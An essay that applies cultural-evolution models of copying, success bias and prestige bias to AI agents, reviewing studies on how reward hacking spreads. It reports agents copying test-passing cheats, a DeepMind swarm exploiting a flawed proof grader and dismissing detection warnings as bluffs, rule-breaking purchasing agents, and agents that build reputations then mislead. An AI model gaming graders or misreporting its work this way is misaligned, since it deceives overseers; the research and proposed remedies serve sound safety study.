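Henrich's *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001) argues from the shape of adoption curves that people adopt innovations mainly by copying selectively. If everyone tested an innovation independently, adoption would be fastest at the start, when the most people have yet to try it, and would then level off. But most of the adoption curves from more than 3,000 studies are S-shaped, with a slow start before adoption speeds up. Hybrid maize, for example, took nine years to reach 20% of farmers in two Iowa communities and only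 six more to reach 99%.

The long, slow start in Iowa suggests that success was not the farmers' only guide. Henrich combined a constant advantage b with a conformist bias of weight a. The overall bias in favour of the innovation is then b(1 − a) + a(2p − 1), which is negative until the innovation reaches this share:

p* = ½ − b(1 − a)/2a

With an advantage of 0.1 and a conformist weight of 0.2, the threshold is 30%. If a smaller share of the population uses the better method, it becomes less common unless somebody supports it. This fits the practice of paying early adopters until 20% to 30% of potential users have adopted an innovation.

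Processes other than success bias can also produce an S-shaped curve, however. In Henrich's equation, the advantage can equally come from a content bias or from the prestige of the first users. People who adopt an innovation as soon as they hear about it will also produce one if the news travels from person to person. To detect success bias, researchers need to vary the apparent success of a variant and keep everything else the same.

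### Hitchhiking

When people copy a great hunter's haircut along with his spears, the haircut spreads by hitchhiking. The term comes from genetics, where a neutral gene can become common because it sits near a useful one.

The success formula shows how fast this happens. Let x_A be the share of A users who have some irrelevant habit, and x_B the share of B users who do. If learners who switch to A copy everything about the person they met, the habit's share of the whole population changes in each round by:

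s p(1 − p)(x_A − x_B)

Suppose that 20% of a population uses the better method, and that 90% of these people write their notes in capitals, compared with 10% of everyone else. With s = 0.5, the share who write in capitals rises from 26% to 32% in one round and eventually reaches 90%, although capitals have no effect on anyone's results. If learners copied only the method, the share would stay at 26%.

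Hitchhiking is a particular risk when agents copy whole files. A skill file that earns a high reward may contain one useful instruction and twenty that make no difference or do harm in other tasks. The reward is for the whole file, so an agent can't tell which instruction helped without testing each one.

### Luck

Payoffs also depend on chance. Suppose method A always earns 10 points, while method B earns 50 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 5. Under Schlag's rule, B users often see A doing better and sometimes switch, while A users occasionally see a B user with 50 points and are then much more likely to switch. The net movement is towards A and is proportional to the difference between the averages, so luck cancels out in a large population.

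Luck does not cancel out if learners copy the top scorer. A learner who looks at ten users of each method has a 65% chance of seeing at least one B user with 50 points, and will then choose B, the worse method. Copying the top scorer favours risky methods, and looking at more people strengthens this effect.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, found signs of such a problem among AI agents. The agents harvested a shared stock that, like fish in a lake, partly regrew between rounds. In some groups the agents could see how well their peers had done, in some they voted on a common rule, and in others they did both or neither. Groups that could only see their peers' results lasted 17.6 rounds on average before the stock collapsed or an agent starved, hardly longer than the 16.2 rounds of groups that did neither.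 Groups that only voted lasted 27.1 rounds.

The researchers suggest that agents imitated short-term winners. Early success can be a poor guide to what will work later even when it isn't due to chance, because an agent that overharvests earns more until the stock runs out. Seeing peers' results did help in some conditions, especially when agents started with unselfish instructions.

### Seeing only the attempts that passed

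Many systems pass on only the work that succeeded, so later agents don't see the failed attempts. If honest attempts usually fail and dishonest ones usually pass, most of the examples that later agents see may be dishonest even when most agents are honest.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani et al., 2026) works out when copying successful work makes cheating grow. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In the paper's chains of agents, each agent received k passing submissions from the previous agent as examples, and nobody checked whether those submissions were honest.

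Suppose that a small share x of the passing submissions are cheats. An agent with k examples has a chance of about kx of seeing one cheat. Let θ be the probability that it then cheats successfully, and u the probability that an agent without such an example solves the task honestly. Cheats make up about kxθ of all attempts and passing work makes up about u, so the share of cheats among the next set of examples is about x multiplied by:

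R = kθ/u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With five examples and a θ of 6%, R is 0.5 when agents can solve 60% of the tasks honestly, and 1.5 when they can solve only 20%. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but harder tasks produce fewer honest solutions, so cheats make up a larger share of the total.

In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats on the full set of programming tasks. On tasks that the copying model solved at most half the time, however, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheater had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common, and the code accumulated comments that made the cheat look more and more reasonable.

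Models differed widely in how often they copied a cheat. Given ten examples of the more contagious kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the failure report, it went on to cheat in about a quarter of cases, which a test of first attempts alone would not have shown.

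### Do AI agents look at results?

Agents show success bias only if they respond to results, and some barely do. In the spatial search experiment described earlier, agents running on GPT-OSS-120B copied their neighbours' positions with little regard for the rewards those positions gave.

Other agents do use results, with mixed benefits. In the skill-file experiments by Jha and colleagues, access to peers helped GLM-5.3-Flash find good skills sooner, raising its average accuracy over the course of learning by 1.3 percentage points. With peers, GPT-OSS-120B needed a third less text to learn. When groups and solo learners used the same amount of text, neither model did clearly better with peers than alone.

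A record of success also influences who gets work. Hu and colleagues had an agent assign each task to one of four programmers based on their earlier submissions and test results. Several models in this role chose a programmer more often when it cheated than when it was honest. The assigning models did not cheat, but their choices would give the cheater more opportunities to be copied.

In another experiment, an agent combined four programmers' submissions into one final answer. When both an honest submission and a cheat had passed the tests, the final answer was almost never a cheat, so these agents were not choosing on success alone. Cheats survived mainly when nothing else had passed.

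### One accepted cheat

The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models from leading companies. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. About four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test cases, and invited agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. Passing that test in a prohibited way counted as cheating.

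GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission automatically labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a cheating submission labeled accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

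In a further experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase came from the first cheat, so agents were not mainly following a majority. The evidence is clearer in an experiment without labels, where 61 of 80 agents (76%) copied the one cheat among six teammates. Unbiased copiers would have done so about 17% of the time, and conformists even less often.

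Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model in the study and in two small open models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It identified exactly what was wrong, so the cheat can't have been too difficult for it to notice or copy.

These results don't establish that Anthropic's models resist such influence and OpenAI's do not, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and Hu and colleagues found the reverse order with older versions and different cheats. Developers who want to know how easily a model copies cheats have to test that model in the setting where they plan to use it.

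### A sign of success, permission or a method

An accepted cheat could influence an agent in several ways. The label may be a sign that the code earns a good result, which would make copying it success bias. It may suggest that the people in charge tolerate cheating despite the written rule. Or the label may matter little, because the record contains working code that the agent would not have written by itself. Vaid changed one part of the record at a time to separate these explanations. All the results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna:

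| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No cheat, but a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat with the label "accepted" and the sentence | 96% |
| The same cheat and sentence without labels | 88% |
| The same cheat and label without the sentence | 81% |
| A cheat with neither | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a line reporting that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
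| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

Seeing a method that works explains much of the copying. Most agents copied a cheat that had neither a label nor the sentence, and in one experiment most copied a cheat that an automatic label marked as rejected. Agents working alone also cheated more often after seeing an unsigned cheat that worked, in 12 of 60 cases, compared with 4 when they had not seen one. Telling them it came from an accepted teammate made no further difference.

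But copying a method can't explain the sentence's effect when it was shown alone, because those agents had no cheat to copy and still cheated about seven times as often. Vaid interprets the sentence as permission, but it could just as well be information about the reward, since an agent can learn from it exactly what earns acceptance.

Other experiments were designed to remove the permission without changing the rest of the record. Adding a heading that labeled the record as for information only reduced GPT-4.1's cheating from 86% to 80%. The heading should have had a larger effect if agents had treated the record mainly as permission. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced cheating to 44%, even though the cheat would still have passed. Some agents may therefore have cheated because they took the accepted code as evidence that the test was right after all, and the note removed that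 reason.

Vaid also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the pattern of activity that appears when the model reads that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 1 is explicit permission, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the unlabelled cheat 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this only weakly supports the permission account. The agents' written reasoning often mentioned acceptance, but such reasoning doesn't always reflect what influenced a model's behavior.

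Even without the label, agents could still learn whether a teammate's code passed, because every agent could run the visible tests. An agent that tries an unlabelled cheat, sees it pass and keeps it is choosing a variant because it succeeds. To separate the effect of success from that of permission, an experiment would have to vary the two independently, for instance by including a cheat that earned a high score but drew a reprimand.

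*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested rule-breaking that requires no special method. Twelve models acted as purchasing assistants. An environmental regulation applied to the purchase, but suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, significantly lowering compliance in only two models.

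Any of these agents could have bought from a cheap supplier without seeing a peer do it, so Okamoto and colleagues measured how they responded to outcomes. A peer's failure influenced the agents more than a peer's success. It isn't clear that they were learning from the peer as such, because a fine is also evidence that somebody enforces the rule.

### Networks, warnings and new tasks

Vaid also tested whether cheating could spread through a large population from a single source. Each of 12 networks contained 256 agents, and each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest work. On one problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

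In the networks that worked on a different problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Whether a cheat spreads evidently depends on the task, but two tasks are too few to tell why.

Seeing honest work fail could also lead agents to cheat. After six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated without having seen anyone else do so. None cheated when the record was empty. This is success bias in reverse, because the agents abandoned a method that seemed not to work.

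Warnings reduced cheating, but their effect depended on when and where they appeared. In a record with one unlabelled cheat, a single chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. But when a label had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled and the warning was the same. An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, had no clear effect. The cheater recommending the cheat in chat didn't increase copying either.

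Seeing a cheat accepted on one problem could make an agent more likely to cheat on the next. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the tendency to cheat mostly did not pass through the notes. Both problems were programming tasks with a faulty test, so this is not yet evidence of a new goal.

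### The DeepMind swarm

In Vaid's experiments, the researcher usually planted the first cheat, but at Google DeepMind one appeared without being planted. The company gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a form that a computer could check. According to Constantin (2026), in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, it wanted to see how the agents would collaborate. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and award no credit.

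The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library, where every agent could study it. The library worked as the kind of success filter Hu and colleagues describe.

Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents had genuinely solved 37 of the problems after 57 minutes. One agent then discovered a flaw in the grader. The agent's false proofs entered the library, and other agents copied the technique and passed it on in messages. Within 27 minutes, the remaining 34 problems counted as solved.

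Only 14 agents cheated, although the speed suggests that most of the swarm did. Nine used the exploit readily, and five joined in after hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected. The remaining 62 never found out about it, because the cheaters had finished the problems before the news reached them. Of the 38 agents that knew, about 37% used the exploit.

The five late converts had watched the library accept one false proof after another, and some concluded that the threat of detection was a bluff. They also faced competition, because a problem disappeared from the list as soon as anyone solved it. An agent could work for a long time on an honest proof and lose the credit to a false one that took almost no effort. In terms of the success formula, cheating widened the gap by raising the cheaters' payoff and reducing everyone else's.

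The agents that objected filed bug reports, suggested repairs to the grader, posted accusations on the message board and demanded that the organisers cancel the cheaters' credit. One said it would stop proving theorems until the problem was dealt with. Another suspected that the exercise was a test of the agents' honesty.

None of this stopped the exploit. Nobody was watching the channel for complaints during the run, and agents couldn't remove a false proof or dispute its acceptance. Vaid's results on warnings are consistent with this, since most of the objections in the swarm came after the system had begun to accept the cheats. But this was a single run with no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the cheating came from copying, or whether the 62 uninformed agents would have joined the cheaters or the objectors.

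### When the environment selects

In these experiments, the agents themselves decided whether to copy. A population can also change when somebody keeps the agents that do well and replaces the others. The replicator equation describes both processes, and simulations of the second show what happens when no agent knows what brings success.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with large numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent replaced it, with instructions rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents. No agent received feedback, and neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the instructions had information about how the market worked.

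In both markets, an agent earned 100 units for any answer. In the first, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the second, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. In a neutral condition, the researchers replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

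| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The neutral condition has the same purpose as the neutral model of copying. Without it, the whole rise of 57 percentage points in the first market would seem to come from selection. Rewriting without selection was followed by a rise of 29 points, perhaps because the model tends to make instructions more elaborate. That rise was not statistically significant in ten runs, but rewriting alone may have caused part of the increase in the first market. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the first market than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower in the second. The increase in text in the first market was not clearly different from the neutral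 result.

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers, because the model works out sums in the text it writes, so agents that wrote less also calculated less. By the end, successful instructions contained phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". This resembles hitchhiking, because a trait without a price changed along with one that had a price, but the two traits were more tightly linked here. Learners can copy a good method without also copying a habit of writing in capitals, whereas these agents could not easily drop their working and stay accurate.

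Ordinary hitchhiking was also possible. In eight of the ten runs of the second market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, so any quirk in that founder's instructions could have spread to the whole population unless later rewriting removed it.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who choose AI assistants by comparing results. Each of 512 simulated users had one of three models and asked it to act either selfishly or for the common good. The models wrote strategies for games in which individual and collective interests conflict. After each set of games, every user looked at another user chosen at random and copied that user's model and instruction with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap in payoff on a scale from 0 to 1.

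Under this rule, users sometimes copy people who did worse. Subtracting these mistakes from the improvements gives the success formula again, with s = tanh(g/2). With a gap of 0.1, s is about 0.05, so selection was fairly weak, but the simulation ran for 2,000 rounds.

In one game, players can keep a unit of money or contribute it to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among them. Each player ends up with two units if everyone contributes, but only one if nobody does. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only about 0.03 of its unit. Selfish players therefore always do better than contributors in the same group, even as the whole group becomes poorer.

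Users who copied higher earners spread the selfish instruction. In groups of 64, it reached 81% to 91% of users across the three games, and collective welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the possible range. In groups of four, welfare was between 57% and 91%. Some small groups consisted entirely of cooperative players by chance, and other users copied them because of their high earnings. Willis and colleagues did not model brand loyalty or the effort of switching, so they treat the results as an indication of risk, not a forecast.

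### Changing the measure

Success bias spreads whatever the measure of success rewards. With the same model and replacement method, accurate agents became common when agents were penalized for mistakes, and inaccurate ones became common when agents were penalized for text. Comparing individual earnings spread selfishness because a user's payoff did not include others' losses. The programming experiments measured success with visible tests, which cheats could pass.

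The most direct remedy is therefore a better measure of success. Vaid recommends that systems mark code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. In the formula for R, a check that lets through a share v of the cheats and a share g of the honest solutions multiplies R by v/g. A check that stopped 90% of cheats and wrongly rejected 20% of honest solutions would reduce R from 1.5 to about 0.19, and cheating would fade.

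This calculation assumes that later agents never see the rejected cheats. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The others stayed in the record with a rejection label, and a third of the agents that read them cheated. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting the rejected cheats would have prevented this.

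## Prestige bias and deference to more capable agents

Success bias works only if learners can tell who is successful, which is hard when a healer's patients may recover by themselves and a good fisher can have a bad month. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), Henrich and Gil-White proposed that people get around this problem by watching whom others defer to. A newcomer who can't judge the healers can still see whose advice others seek and whom they listen to without interrupting.

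An AI agent has a similar problem when another agent gives it advice. It may see the adviser's title, the quality and length of the adviser's argument, or a record of the adviser's past answers. Some of these cues indicate ability better than others, and agents respond to some more than others.

### Why people defer to the skilled

Henrich and Gil-White begin with learners who try to copy the most skilled people they can find. Many skills are hard to learn from a distance, so learners gain by spending time close to an expert. Experts have little reason to accept every would-be pupil, so learners offer deference in exchange for access, through praise, gifts or help with chores. Once many people do this, newcomers can see who receives the most deference and start by copying that person.

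Prestige in this sense differs from dominance, which rests on the power to harm or punish. An apprentice obeys a foreman who could dismiss him, but he studies how the master carpenter he admires works. People seek out prestigious individuals, watch them closely and copy them, but tend to keep their distance from dominant ones and look away. One person can have both kinds of rank, as a respected head teacher does.

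The account fits AI agents only in part. An agent can read another agent's files without winning its favour, so it doesn't need to defer to gain access, and no pattern of deference builds up to guide newcomers. Any rank agents have usually comes from a designer, who writes a title into their instructions or publishes a ranking.

### When attention no longer tracks skill

Other people's attention is a useful cue to skill only if some of those people have judged the skill for themselves. Suppose two equally skilled teachers start with one pupil each, and each newcomer chooses a teacher with a probability equal to that teacher's current share of the pupils. In the long run, every split of the pupils is equally likely, so one time in five, one teacher ends up with more than 90% of them despite being no better than the other.

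People can also produce such attention on purpose. *Internet 3.0* (2025), which proposes a way to rank AI agents, simulated a clique of five to ten agents that preferred to call on one another for help. The clique's members were slightly slower and riskier than average. Of the four ranking methods tested, the one based only on how often others used an agent gave the clique the most weight.

Prestige can even change what people admire. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1985 that this can set off a runaway process, much like the one that may have produced the peacock's tail. Imagine that people admire houses somewhat larger than the average, and that the owners of large houses admire still larger ones. Learners who copy these owners acquire both their houses and their taste. Let g be the gap between the size people admire and the average size. In a simple version of the model, the average size grows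 by cg in each round, where c is the strength of the copying. The admired size grows by kcg, where k is the number of rooms by which a person's ideal house grows for each extra room in their own. The new gap is:

g′ = g[1 + c(k − 1)]

If k is below 1, the gap closes and house sizes settle. If k is above 1, the gap widens every round and houses keep growing until something, such as cost, stops them. With c = 0.2 and k = 1.5, the gap grows by 10% a round. Boyd and Richerson's example comes from the Micronesian island of Pohnpei, where men earned prestige by bringing enormous yams to feasts.

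### Fijian villages and a mixed record

Some of the best field evidence on prestige comes from Fiji. In *On the nature of cultural transmission networks*, Henrich and James Broesch (2011) studied whom villagers aged ten and over preferred to learn from in fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants. The villagers favoured people they considered successful or knowledgeable in the subject. They also favoured people with a reputation in one of the other subjects, so a good yam grower was more likely to have pupils in fishing. The theory predicts this crossing of domains. Choosing teachers this way may also be reasonable, if people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

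*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) examines Fijian taboos against eating certain sea creatures during pregnancy and breastfeeding. The taboos target the most toxic species. Henrich and Henrich estimate that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Women learned the taboos from their families and from locally prestigious people, so deference seems to have helped spread effective rules.

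In *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (2012), Maciej Chudek and colleagues manipulated prestige, which neither Fijian study had done. Children aged three and four saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds that the children learned from the watched adult were more than twice the odds that they learned from the ignored one. The effect was domain-specific in a second experiment, where bystanders' attention to an adult who was using tools led children to copy her tool use but not her food preferences.

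Ángel Jiménez and Mesoudi reviewed the field in *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019) and found evidence both for and against the idea that people use prestige to choose whom to copy. They then ran an experiment in which 192 people passed on arguments about replacing school textbooks with tablets. The prestige of an argument's source had no reliable effect on how well people transmitted it.

Whether participants can see how successful others are may explain part of this mixed record. Charlotte Brand and colleagues (2020) ran an online quiz in which 269 people could copy one another's answers. Participants relied on scores when they could see them, and otherwise used the number of times someone had been copied as a cue. This suggests that people use prestige as a substitute for information about success, so experiments that provide better information should find little prestige bias.

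### Titles and roles

The simplest way to test an AI agent's deference is to attach a person's rank to an answer and provide nothing else. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They followed each question with a single line stating that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, the ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician.

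A small version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 54% of the questions from one medical exam when given no suggestion. Its accuracy fell to 52% after a wrong suggestion from a first-year student, 45% after one from a chief resident and 19% after one from a physician. It rose to 92% when the physician's suggestion was correct. The model was also more confident after a physician's wrong suggestion than with no suggestion.

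On the algebra questions, Qwen 2.5 14B did better after wrong suggestions from any of the four ranks than after no suggestion, so the extra line must have affected it in some way besides passing on an opinion. Mammen and colleagues conclude that models designed to reason are about as susceptible as others. But they read each model's preferred letter directly, without letting it write anything first, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

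Status also affects persuasion in longer conversations. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave pairs of agents unequal roles, such as principal and teacher or bishop and priest, and had one try to change the other's mind. In all six models, persuaders succeeded more often when they had the higher status. With Qwen 2.5 7B, high-status persuaders succeeded 31% of the time and low-status ones 25%. The listener's deference may not explain the whole difference, because an agent playing a principal may also argue differently from one playing a teacher.

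A principal has authority over a teacher, so these pairs mix prestige with dominance. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, came closer to separating the two. An agent representing the general public and a partner in one of nine roles discussed which of two texts was better written. Some roles carried formal power (such as judge or foreman), while others suggested personal respect (such as mentor) or expertise (such as specialist).

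On one set of texts, GPT-4o's agreement with its partner's first verdict rose over the first four turns by two or three percentage points if the partner had formal power, and by seven or eight if the partner was an expert or a respected figure. Prestige theory would predict this order. However, DeepSeek R1 showed no such consistent difference, perhaps because its agents already agreed in 78% to 93% of cases at the start. The categories are also debatable, since the researchers counted a supervisor as a respected figure rather than a holder of formal power.

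Choi and colleagues attribute the influence of these roles mainly to stubbornness. Agents with authoritative roles kept to their positions, while the general-public agents were flexible. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) similarly found that an agent's influence on its group was closely related to its stubbornness and less closely to its competence. An authoritative role may therefore help an agent's view to spread partly by making the agent more stubborn. This effect isn't prestige bias, which is a tendency of the learner.

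Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a hospital in which a senior clinician's title could have affected only the learners. Five agents worked in sequence, each passing its work to the next. The second agent recommended a treatment plan that followed clinical guidelines. The third played the senior clinician, and its instructions made it dismissive of data and led it to propose a worse plan. The fourth checked for errors such as allergies and wrong doses, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

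In ten runs that didn't mention the clinician's standing, the final plan always followed the guidelines. In ten other runs, the instructions for the last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced but also warned that authorities may be wrong. The final plan in these runs was always the worse one. Since every run used the same clinical inputs, the experiment shows that describing the clinician as highly experienced can reliably change the outcome of one case, but it doesn't show how often this would happen across different cases.

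### Ability that shows in the message

An agent can also infer ability from what a peer writes. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of six agents. One agent made the final decision after reading an answer and a short justification from each of its five peers. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the rest tried to answer correctly. The models were Qwen 2.5 in two sizes, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

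The researchers then changed which model wrote the misleading messages. The deciding agent saw only "agent 1", "agent 2" and so on, and nothing in its prompt identified a peer as more capable. With three misleading peers out of five, its accuracy was as follows:

| Deciding agent | Task | Misled by Qwen 2.5 7B | Misled by Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Questions that test for social stereotypes | 75% | 70% |
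| Qwen 2.5 7B | Difficult exam questions | 30% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Deciding whether a request needs a software tool | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Questions that test for social stereotypes | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Difficult exam questions | 37% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Deciding whether a request needs a software tool | 39% | 9% |

In every row, the larger model did more damage. Ko and colleagues call this an effect of perceived expertise, but they did not measure what the deciding agent perceived. A larger model may write more convincing false arguments or follow the instruction to mislead more reliably. Either would produce these results even if the deciding agent formed no view of its peers' ability.

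Factors other than general capability also mattered. In several tasks, Qwen 2.5 14B misled the Qwen agents more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. Agents running on Gemma 3 12B were also misled more by copies of their own model. Their accuracy on the stereotype questions was 76% when those copies misled them and 86% when GPT-4o did. The researchers suggest that arguments in a familiar style are more likely to persuade models.

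A single stronger peer had much less effect. In one example, a Qwen 2.5 7B agent followed one misleading 14B peer over four peers that had the right answer. This was unusual. On average, replacing a lone misleading 7B peer with a 14B one reduced the agent's accuracy on the stereotype questions only from 89% to 87%. Larger peers had most of their influence when they were also the majority.

### Length and confident style

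People often assume that those who talk a lot are competent. To test whether AI agents do the same, Ko and colleagues varied the length of one misleading peer's justifications from one sentence to three paragraphs, while the other four peers wrote one sentence each.

The longest justifications clearly reduced Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on stereotype questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, from 81% to 72% on questions about gender and from 91% to 81% on questions about race. It hardly changed when the passage did not settle the question and the right response was "unknown". On the exam questions, longer justifications reduced accuracy by less than two points. A three-paragraph message also contains more argument than a single sentence, so the effect may not come from length itself.

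Ko and colleagues told three misleading peers to present themselves as trustworthy experts, to use logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. Compared with neutral justifications, none of these styles further reduced the 7B Qwen agent's accuracy, and some slightly increased it. The 14B agent was more vulnerable to claims of expertise and to logical presentation in all four groups of exam subjects. On the stereotype questions without a definite answer, each of the three styles reduced its accuracy, by up to seven points. Style had no effect when the passage contained the answer.

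Some evidence suggests that models process expert titles and expert writing style in related ways. Mammen and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differed between reading answers written like a professor's and answers written like a school pupil's, none of which mentioned anyone's rank. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity, misleading suggestions with an expert's title did less harm.

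### A record of past accuracy

A track record is more direct evidence of ability than a title or a style. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared how much track records and titles influenced three small open models. Each agent argued for one answer, then read a peer's argument for another. A short description presented the peer as a tenured professor in the field or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

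The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that the agent would choose the peer's answer over its own:

| Model | Strong record instead of a poor one | Professor instead of an ordinary person | Professor with a poor record instead of no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The record mattered more than the title in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. The researchers could usually tell from Qwen's internal activity whether the peer was a professor, even though the title had little effect on the answer.

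These results seem to conflict with the strong effect of rank that Mammen and colleagues found, probably because the agents had different information. In the one-line suggestions, the title was the only clue to whether the suggestion was good, whereas Batra and colleagues also supplied an argument and often a record. Similarly, human participants in the quiz used prestige when scores were hidden and otherwise relied on scores. The models and methods also differed, so only an experiment that adds a record to the one-line suggestions would show whether the extra information explains the difference.

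A stated record is only as reliable as its source. The records in this experiment were a few words in a prompt, and the agents could not check them. Systems that calculate reputations from real results have a different weakness, because an agent can answer honestly until its reputation is high and then mislead. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three such agents that outvote seven honest ones because their votes carry more weight.

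### Sound deference and excessive deference

Following a better-informed peer is often the right thing to do. Suppose an agent's own answer has a probability a of being right. A peer that answers such questions correctly with probability b gives a different answer. If their errors are independent and all wrong options are equally likely, the odds that the peer is right and the agent wrong, and not the reverse, are:

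[b/(1 − b)] ÷ [a/(1 − a)]

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, the odds are nearly four to one in favour of the peer, so the agent should switch, even though it will sometimes give up a correct answer. If it has checked its answer and a is 0.99, the odds are eleven to one in its own favour, and it should keep its answer whatever title the peer has.

When an agent gives up a right answer after hearing from a peer, that suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because an agent that was nearly guessing had little reason to keep its answer. Deference is most clearly excessive when a cue sways an agent that already has good reasons for its right answer, or can see better evidence than the peer's word.

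By this standard, the medical exam results are less alarming than they look. The DeepSeek model scored 92% when the physician was right, 19% when the physician was wrong and 54% without a suggestion. Following the physician's suggestions therefore improves its average score as long as the physician is right at least 48% of the time. A real physician would surely do better than that on questions written for medical students. Nothing in the model's input indicated that the researchers had made the physician wrong in half of the tests.

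The simulated hospital is a clearer case of excessive deference. The last agents in the line had a plan based on clinical guidelines, but a remark about a colleague's experience was enough to make them drop it. The long justifications in Ko and colleagues' study also meet the standard, because the agent had a passage that contained the answer.

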